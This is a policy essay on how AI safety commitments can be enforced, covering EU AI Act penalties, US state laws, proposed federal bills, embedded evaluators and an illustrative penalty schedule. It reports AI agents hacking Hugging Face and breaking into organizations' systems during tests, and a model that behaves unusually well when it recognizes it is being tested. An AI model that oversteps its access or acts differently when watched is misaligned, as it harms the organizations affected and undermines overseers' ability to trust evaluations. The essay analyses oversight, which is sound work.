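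For a year, a provider could neglect its duties without risking a fine. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, calls the Commission's approach during that year "very cooperative" (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Lenient enforcement makes sense while the rules are new and their requirements are unclear. The two years given to older models are harder to defend, because leading developers replace their best models every few months. Many of the older ones will probably be out of use by August 2027 without ever having had to comply.

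### Eleven days' revenue, or the European market

The Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models for an intentional or negligent breach of the AI Act. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a provider that ignores a request for information or answers it misleadingly, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

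Three per cent of a year's turnover is about 11 days' revenue:

0.03 × 365 = 10.95 days

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Because the maximum is based on the previous year's turnover, it is a smaller share of current revenue for a fast-growing company. If revenue has tripled since that year, the maximum is less than four days of current revenue.

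The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

Suppose the company with a turnover of €20 billion makes a fifth of its sales in the EU. Losing those sales would cost as much as the maximum fine after about 55 days, and €2 billion after six months. But the company also has to consider how likely each penalty is. If it expects a one-in-four chance of the maximum fine and a one-in-twenty chance of a six-month ban, its expected loss is €150 million from the fine and €100 million from the ban.

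The Commission has good reasons to avoid a ban. European businesses that had built products on the model would suddenly lose access to it, and the US government would probably retaliate. Even a fine is politically risky. Soares reports that when the Commission announced a €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price".

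The fine is therefore probably the stronger threat for late paperwork or a poor risk assessment. The ban becomes more credible if a model is plainly dangerous, because the Commission would then want it off the market anyway. Orders to fix a specific problem fall between the two. Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the software company Veeam, expects these to outnumber large fines in the first year. He says in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) that an order to stop using a system until someone proves it complies could hurt more than a fine.

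### Information requests, but no fines yet

In July 2026, just before the Commission's new powers took effect, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations' systems during tests. Both companies had told the Commission before disclosing the incidents publicly, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

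The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set, the office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that hadn't published proper summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the office.

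The AI Office later sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the break-ins. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarized by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the office asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected anyone in the EU and what the companies had changed since. Both companies had replied by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026).

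On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It hasn't fined anyone under these rules so far.

The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told Euronews that this puts the companies' tests out of the Commission's reach. But Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to address risks that arise during development, and Bloomberg's sources say the break-ins could count as a failure to assess those risks. The second reading seems closer to the law's purpose, because an agent that breaks into a company's systems does the same damage whether or not its developer has started selling it. A court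 may well give more weight to the exemption, though, in which case the nonbinding White House accord would cover what happens during training while the EU's binding law largely wouldn't.

The Commission also depends heavily on what companies tell it. Several campaign groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about evaluation results and computing power. The EU already has some ways to do this. It can test models with independent experts and receive anonymous whistleblower reports, and it has added 38 staff to the AI Office, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*.

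Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She is probably right, but a fine would also set the wrong tone if a court later annulled it because of the research exemption. The Commission therefore has a defensible reason to spend the autumn asking questions.

### The duties that moved

The AI Act's dates for general-purpose models have held so far. But Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that an amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed the Act's separate rules for *high-risk* systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses whether someone should get a loan.

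| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Built into regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

It also gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply with Article 50(2), on machine-readable marks for AI-generated content, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2026).

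The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. Companies were supposed to use these standards to show that a system was accurate and secure enough, but the European standards bodies had missed their 2025 deadline. Many governments had also been slow to appoint authorities to enforce the rules. The Commission argued that it was unfair to hold companies to duties that nobody had spelled out. It also wanted to reduce the cost of regulation for European businesses.

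Digital rights campaigners objected that people denied a job or a loan by an algorithm would wait longer for protection. The delay also put companies that had prepared on time at a disadvantage. The amendment took effect only six days before the first group of duties was due to start, so a company that had done nothing until then had taken a considerable risk and benefited from it. European carmakers had a similar experience in 2025.

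The Commission had first proposed that the duties begin once the standards were ready, and no later than the new dates. Parliament and the governments chose fixed dates instead. This was probably wise, because industry experts do much of the work on the standards and would have had some influence over when their own employers had to comply. But if the standards are late again in 2027, the Commission will have the same argument for another extension.

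Developers of general-purpose models have had a finished code since July 2025, so they can't use quite the same excuse. That may help explain why their dates didn't change.

### California and New York

US states have gone further than Congress. California and New York both have laws for *large frontier developers*, which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

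| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

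These penalties are far smaller than the EU's. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million in about 26 minutes. Penalties for several violations could add up, but it would take hundreds of violations to match the maximum European fine. New York's legislature originally passed maximums of $10 million and $30 million, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated them down before signing the law. The industry gained easier terms in advance, much as British firms do when they bargain over their energy targets.

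Penalties this small can probably enforce only cheap duties, such as publishing a document or reporting an incident.

Neither law would directly penalize a company for failing to hire the auditor it promised the White House. But California can penalize a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, so a developer could make part of the accord legally binding by copying it into that document. If its framework required a yearly outside audit, for example, it could be penalized for skipping one. It could later remove the requirement, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days. The safest course legally is to promise the audit at the White House and leave it out of the framework.

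### How Congress could remove the state laws

A valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it, a principle called *pre-emption*. If Congress barred states from regulating frontier developers, California could no longer penalize a company for ignoring its own framework, even if Congress created no federal duty to replace the state one. The accord's signatories would then face even less legal pressure at home, and most of what remained would come from shareholders and the Federal Trade Commission.

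In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a shorter freeze that two House members proposed in June 2026. Their later bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The California and New York laws mainly cover risk transparency and incident reporting.

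The president can't repeal a state law, but he can put pressure on the states. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, a bill much like California's law passed a House committee without opposition. The White House then wrote to the state's Senate majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter may not have been the only reason, but both states gave way without any federal law requiring them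 to.

Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, argues that companies need one national standard because different rules in each state are expensive, especially for small businesses. That argument is weaker for these two laws, which cover only very large companies and have similar requirements. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, objects that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Even a failed attempt at pre-emption can weaken the state laws, because a company that expects them to disappear has less reason to spend money on complying.

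A freeze looks less likely since the November 2026 elections, which gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. One of the House bill's two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. But her party will have 56 seats in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and most bills need 60 votes there. Until some Republicans agree to a federal law, the states' penalties will remain in force unless a court strikes them down or the states drop them.

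## Proposals for milestones and penalties that could bind AI developers

California can penalize a large AI developer for breaking its own safety framework, but the developer decides what the framework requires. Since the summer of 2026, members of Congress and the developers themselves have proposed arrangements that would limit this discretion. AI presents two difficulties that the older cases mostly didn't: models change a great deal between deadlines, and there is no agreed unit for measuring their safety.

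### How much changes between two deadlines

Two years between milestones is sensible for a state building sewage works, but it may be far too long for AI. One measure of AI progress is the length of task a model can complete, counted as the time a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 64 in two years, compared with about 1.7 in three months. A model that could complete one-hour tasks when the parties agreed on a two-year milestone could complete tasks of eight working days by the time the milestone fell due.

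The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, has review intervals of both lengths. The table lists these intervals from the bill's text (House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) and applies the four-month doubling.

| What the bill would have someone review or report | At least every | Growth in task length meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Risks from a developer's internal use of its own models | 3 months (or another agreed schedule) | 1.7 times |
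| An outside verifier's assessment of the largest developers | 6 months | 2.8 times |
| The government's minimum requirements for safety frameworks | 1 year | 8 times |
| The thresholds that decide which models and companies the law covers | 2 years | 64 times |

The law would initially cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and the official in charge could raise that figure but not lower it. If a better training method produced an equally dangerous model with fewer calculations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

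The bill would also take a long time to start working. A new under secretary of commerce would have 180 days to write licensing rules for outside verifiers. The largest developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier, whose first report might take another six months. That adds up to two years even if the under secretary licensed a verifier on the day the rules came out. Any delay by the under secretary would also delay the companies' deadline.

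### Dates, triggers and gates

A calendar date suits a milestone such as hiring an auditor, which a company can do regardless of its models' capabilities. For safeguards, a capability trigger works better because the pace of AI progress is uncertain, but only if someone tests the model at the right time. A company that tested only every six months could discover that its model had passed the trigger months earlier. METR found that developers typically plan to test during training as well as before and after release.

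A *gate* is a requirement that a company must meet before taking a particular step, such as starting a training run. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring *safety cases*, which could serve as gates. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case is harder to make before training, because the model doesn't exist yet.

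A company that misses a deadline can keep working until the enforcing body penalizes it. At a gate, the company must wait until someone accepts its evidence, so it has a strong reason to produce that evidence quickly. Gates also adjust to the pace of development, since a company that trains new models twice as often reaches them twice as often.

But a company could divide one large training run into several small ones, or keep improving an old model instead of starting a new one. A gate also does little to bind a company that controls it. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI set that condition itself and could have dropped it.

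### What outsiders can measure

The most important outcome in AI safety is a disaster that may never happen. Suppose better safeguards cut a company's yearly chance of causing one from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Over five years, the company has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding a disaster without the safeguards and a 95 per cent chance with them, so a clean record is very weak evidence that they work. Smaller incidents are more common, but a company that looks harder for them finds more and can appear less safe than one that doesn't look.

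Models may also behave better during tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the Anthropic model recognized many tests and then generally behaved unusually well. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognition, it misbehaved more in some cases, though it still did at least as well as earlier models. European carmakers' laboratory figures were also misleading, but researchers could check them by driving the cars.

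Outside evaluators can judge what a company does more reliably. They can check whether it ran the tests it promised, who can copy its model weights, and whether its staff fixed a known weakness.

### Embedded evaluators

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The next steps would be common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed on its own only to giving evaluators this access. The essay also links to an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which can add to public pressure but has no enforcing body.

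Anthropic at least partly kept this promise within five weeks. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticize publicly. Other evaluators have weaker rights; SecureBio, a biosecurity group, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

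According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic says evaluators need expertise, independence, enough access and freedom to publish. Evaluation teams may also need more people. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier AI lab and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents.

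Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would adopt embedded evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In mid-October, UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* still described this as a promise. By December, the blogger thezvi wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs were letting evaluators in but not giving them the full access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

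In the compliance condition, embedded evaluators raise p, the chance that somebody detects a miss. They don't create a penalty, because METR can publish criticism but can't stop a training run.

### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asked for a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing further. The law would also limit *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models build their own successors. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, the limit could be a 60-to-90-day wait before a powerful new model helps develop the next one. The government could also block models it considered unsafe.

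The wait slows development most when development is fastest. If each new model takes six months to build with its predecessor's help, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle to about nine months. If AI cuts those six months to one, the same wait lengthens the cycle from one month to about four, so a company could build three generations a year instead of twelve. This assumes that work on the next model stops during the wait. If staff and older models kept working on it, as they could, the wait would slow development less.

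Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which in the faster case would still allow about eight generations a year. To improve security, it also delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks, to January 2027. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that Anthropic has found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems, though outsiders can't judge their severity from this number.

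Anthropic probably gives something up by delaying, which makes the delay better evidence of intent than another published plan. But Anthropic will decide in January whether its own work is good enough, and *Страх от загуба на контрол* points out that it released two new frontier models in November, the month it announced the delay. Its 14-day rule also exempts safety research and applies only to models that advance the frontier, so somebody has to judge what counts as safety research and which models advance the frontier.

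Thezvi supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that a law could stop companies from gaming them. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and kept a separate one for its own policy. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, thinks slowing down is not enough and wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

### Four bills with penalties

The table is based on the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), and Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

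| Bill | Who sets the requirement | Who finds a miss | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Department sets minimums, and each company writes its framework | A yearly auditor, plus a licensed verifier for the largest companies | Up to $1 million per violation per day; Commerce can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's draft | The law requires tests, and each company writes a safety plan | Outside evaluators registered with Commerce | For an imminent disaster, a federal judge can halt the model if Commerce asks |
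| AI Kill Switch Act | The federal cybersecurity agency | The Department of Homeland Security | Up to $2 million a day for having no kill switch, and up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Congress makes testing compulsory above a computing threshold | The Department of Energy | The company can't release a model it hasn't submitted |

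The Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, comes closest to making safety a condition of a licence. Amodei suggested something similar in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. The Decoder reports that he compared his proposal to inspecting aircraft before they enter service.

The FRONTIER Act's daily fine would work well for cheap duties. If an auditor costs $5 million, a company that refuses to hire one could owe more than that within a week. The fine also grows with the delay, whereas Europe set a later target when the carmakers failed to keep their promise. State attorneys general could also sue, so companies would have less reason to count on an administration's reluctance to enforce the Act. However, a federal case would put the states' cases on hold.

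The bill also gives verifiers a reason to report problems. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection, unless it could show that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the company failed to carry out. But the bill treats protection as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that expects its model to help cure major diseases could use this standard to justify a great deal of risk.

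Suspension is a much heavier penalty. Commerce could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days and a final one for 90 days, which Commerce could renew if it made a new finding. A company that defied an order could owe up to $10 million per violation per day.

Anthropic's draft would require Commerce to persuade a judge before suspending a model. Commerce would have to show a foreseeable, near-term danger that the model would cause over $1 billion in damage or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Anthropic has an obvious reason to want a judge involved, since an export order led it to withdraw two models in June. A judge could prevent a politically motivated suspension but might delay an urgent one.

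Neither suspension power would help much with an ordinary missed milestone, because a company can be a year late with its safeguards without posing an imminent danger. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supports the FRONTIER Act but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses early.

The drafts also differ from what their supporters now say about state laws. Anthropic's bill would override some state laws, but Amodei wrote in a November essay that states should be free to go further in most areas. Trahan is rewriting her bill for a similar reason.

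None of these proposals is law yet. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a floor vote was possible in December. Hawley and Blumenthal were also pressing for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). OpenAI has asked for mandatory national rules too (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). But the president could veto any bill, and *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (WLRN, 2026) reports that he dismissed the companies' September calls for a slowdown.

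### Rivals who don't take part

Google released four new Gemini models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan blog post. A federal law would at least bind Google and Anthropic equally, but it couldn't directly control what Chinese companies do in China. The same post reports Amodei's view that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. Two 90-day waits a year could take up to six months, if each delayed the next model by its full length.

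Amodei proposes continuing to restrict China's access to advanced chips while seeking an agreement. That may slow Chinese companies, but it also makes an agreement harder to reach. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes China's Global Times as calling Amodei's essay an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

Developers could also promise to slow down on the condition that all their leading rivals make the same promise. The Montreal Protocol had a similar condition, taking effect only when enough countries had ratified it. Such a condition removes the risk of going first, but if every rival must join, any one of them can block the slowdown by refusing.

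Such a promise might also break competition law, because it looks like an agreement among competitors to restrict what they produce. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. He still wants companies to set standards together while they wait for a law, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Congress could avoid most of the problem by imposing the same delay on every company, since the companies wouldn't need to make an agreement with each other.

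### Fines for bad news

A penalty for incidents can lead companies to hide them. Suppose a company is fined 10 if it reports an incident and 30 if it is caught hiding one, but outsiders discover only one hidden incident in five. The expected fine for hiding is 6, which is less than 10, so the company hides the incident. If the law fines only concealment, and bad publicity from reporting loses the company 2, it does better to report, because 2 is less than 6.

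The FRONTIER Act mostly follows this approach. Developers would have 72 hours to report a serious incident confidentially, and could be fined for failing to report. But an honest report might reveal that the company had broken its own framework, which the bill also penalizes. Reducing the fine for companies that report their own breaches would weaken the incentive to hide them.

Regulators also depend on the industry for knowledge. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, and the information that companies most want to protect can be relevant to a model's risks. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. The FRONTIER Act would bar auditors from having a financial interest in a developer and bar developers from tying payment to the results, but developers would still choose and pay their auditors. If the regulator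 chose the auditor and paid it from a fee on all developers, the auditor would have less reason to please any one company.

Officials who knew more wouldn't necessarily use their power well. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains in the Freedom Bunker post that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but doesn't address how to control the officials who could shut it down. Both suspension bills partly address this concern by requiring officials to justify an order before a judge, though they do so in different ways.

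### The case against binding schedules

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that the main risks are still poorly understood and that proper research could take decades. In his view, premature regulation, or even early pressure to follow voluntary standards, could impose bad rules. He would rather have companies publish rough commitments, find out what is wrong with them and keep revising them, much as they develop their products.

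Experience since then partly supports him. Anthropic's quick tests of biological knowledge stopped being informative once its models passed most of them. A law requiring those tests would have made companies keep running them, leaving their safety staff less time to look for new dangers. Amodei also says that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. A schedule written that year could have delayed useful products without improving safety much.

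Binding rules can also lead companies to promise less. A company that can revise its framework freely may set an ambitious goal and admit later that it fell short. If missing the goal brings a fine of a million dollars a day, its lawyers will advise it to promise only what it is sure to deliver. If the rules turn out to be wrong, the companies that obey them also fall behind those that evade them or work abroad.

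This is a strong argument against fixing tests or thresholds in law for years at a time. It is much less convincing against requiring companies to admit evaluators, report incidents and fix the weaknesses that evaluators find, because those duties don't depend on predicting the next danger. Companies also learn little from revising a promise just before it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic did this with its security standard in 2025, and may have done the same when it removed its pause pledge.

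### An illustrative schedule for three developers

The following schedule is an illustration with invented figures. Suppose Congress passes a law that covers three developers, X, Y and Z. Each deposits $1 billion with the Treasury, which deducts any fines and returns the rest if the developer stops training frontier models.

| Milestone | Test | Fallback rule | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 60 days, give an outside evaluator employee-level access | The evaluator confirms it publicly | Commerce appoints an evaluator if the company hasn't agreed on one | $1 million a day |
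| Every three months, fix the serious weaknesses in the evaluator's last report | The evaluator checks again | A second evaluator settles any dispute within 14 days | $1 million a day for each weakness, counted from the date of that report |
| Before each larger training run, make a safety case that meets a common standard | The evaluator accepts it | If the three can't agree on a standard, the strictest rule in any of their frameworks applies on each point | A ban on using or selling the model for twice as long as the company jumped ahead |

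The law's fallback uses the frameworks as they stood when the bill was introduced in Congress, so that nobody gains by weakening one during the negotiations. Each company is probably stricter than the others on something, which gives all three a reason to agree on a standard.

Suppose Z could save $40 million by ignoring a weakness. The evaluator would notice four times in five, and the Treasury would then deduct the fine nine times in ten. After 90 days, the fine would be $90 million, so Z's expected loss would be about $65 million. This is more than Z would save, so Z fixes the weakness.

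The training gate is harder to enforce. Suppose X would gain $2 billion by starting a run 90 days before the evaluator accepts its safety case. A fine of $10 million a day would cost it only $900 million, even if the fine were sure to be imposed. If every 90 days of delay costs X $2 billion, the 180-day ban would cost it $4 billion. With a 95 per cent chance that evaluators detect an early start, the ban would deter X only if X thought Commerce was at least 53 per cent likely to impose it.

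The next table applies the ten conditions for compliance.

| Condition | Does the schedule meet it? |
|---|---|
| Meeting the milestone costs something | Yes, in repairs and waiting time |
| An outsider can detect a miss in time | Mostly, though a model may still behave better during tests |
| The enforcing body already has the power | Yes, once the law passes |
| Enforcement costs less than leniency, or follows a fixed rule | Yes for deductions from the deposit; doubtful for the ban |
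| The expected loss is larger than the saving | Yes for repairs; for the gate, only if Commerce is likely enough to act |
| The penalty charges for lost time | Yes, because fines run from the evaluator's report and the ban lasts twice as long as the head start |
| Each party answers for its own share | Yes |
| Mild sanctions come before heavy ones | Yes for repairs; the gate has only the ban |
| A penalty still applies at the end and to reversals | Partly; the checks have no final date, but Congress can repeal the law |
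| The fallback leaves every party worse off than a reasonable deal | Probably, if each framework is the strictest on some point |

The ban is the weakest part. If X is the leading American developer and a Chinese company is six months behind, the United States could lose its lead during a 180-day ban. X would therefore expect Commerce to hesitate to impose one, and might start the run early. A shorter ban could work better if Commerce were more willing to use it. A 120-day ban would cost X about $2.7 billion, which is just enough to make it wait if it expects an 80% chance that Commerce will impose the ban.
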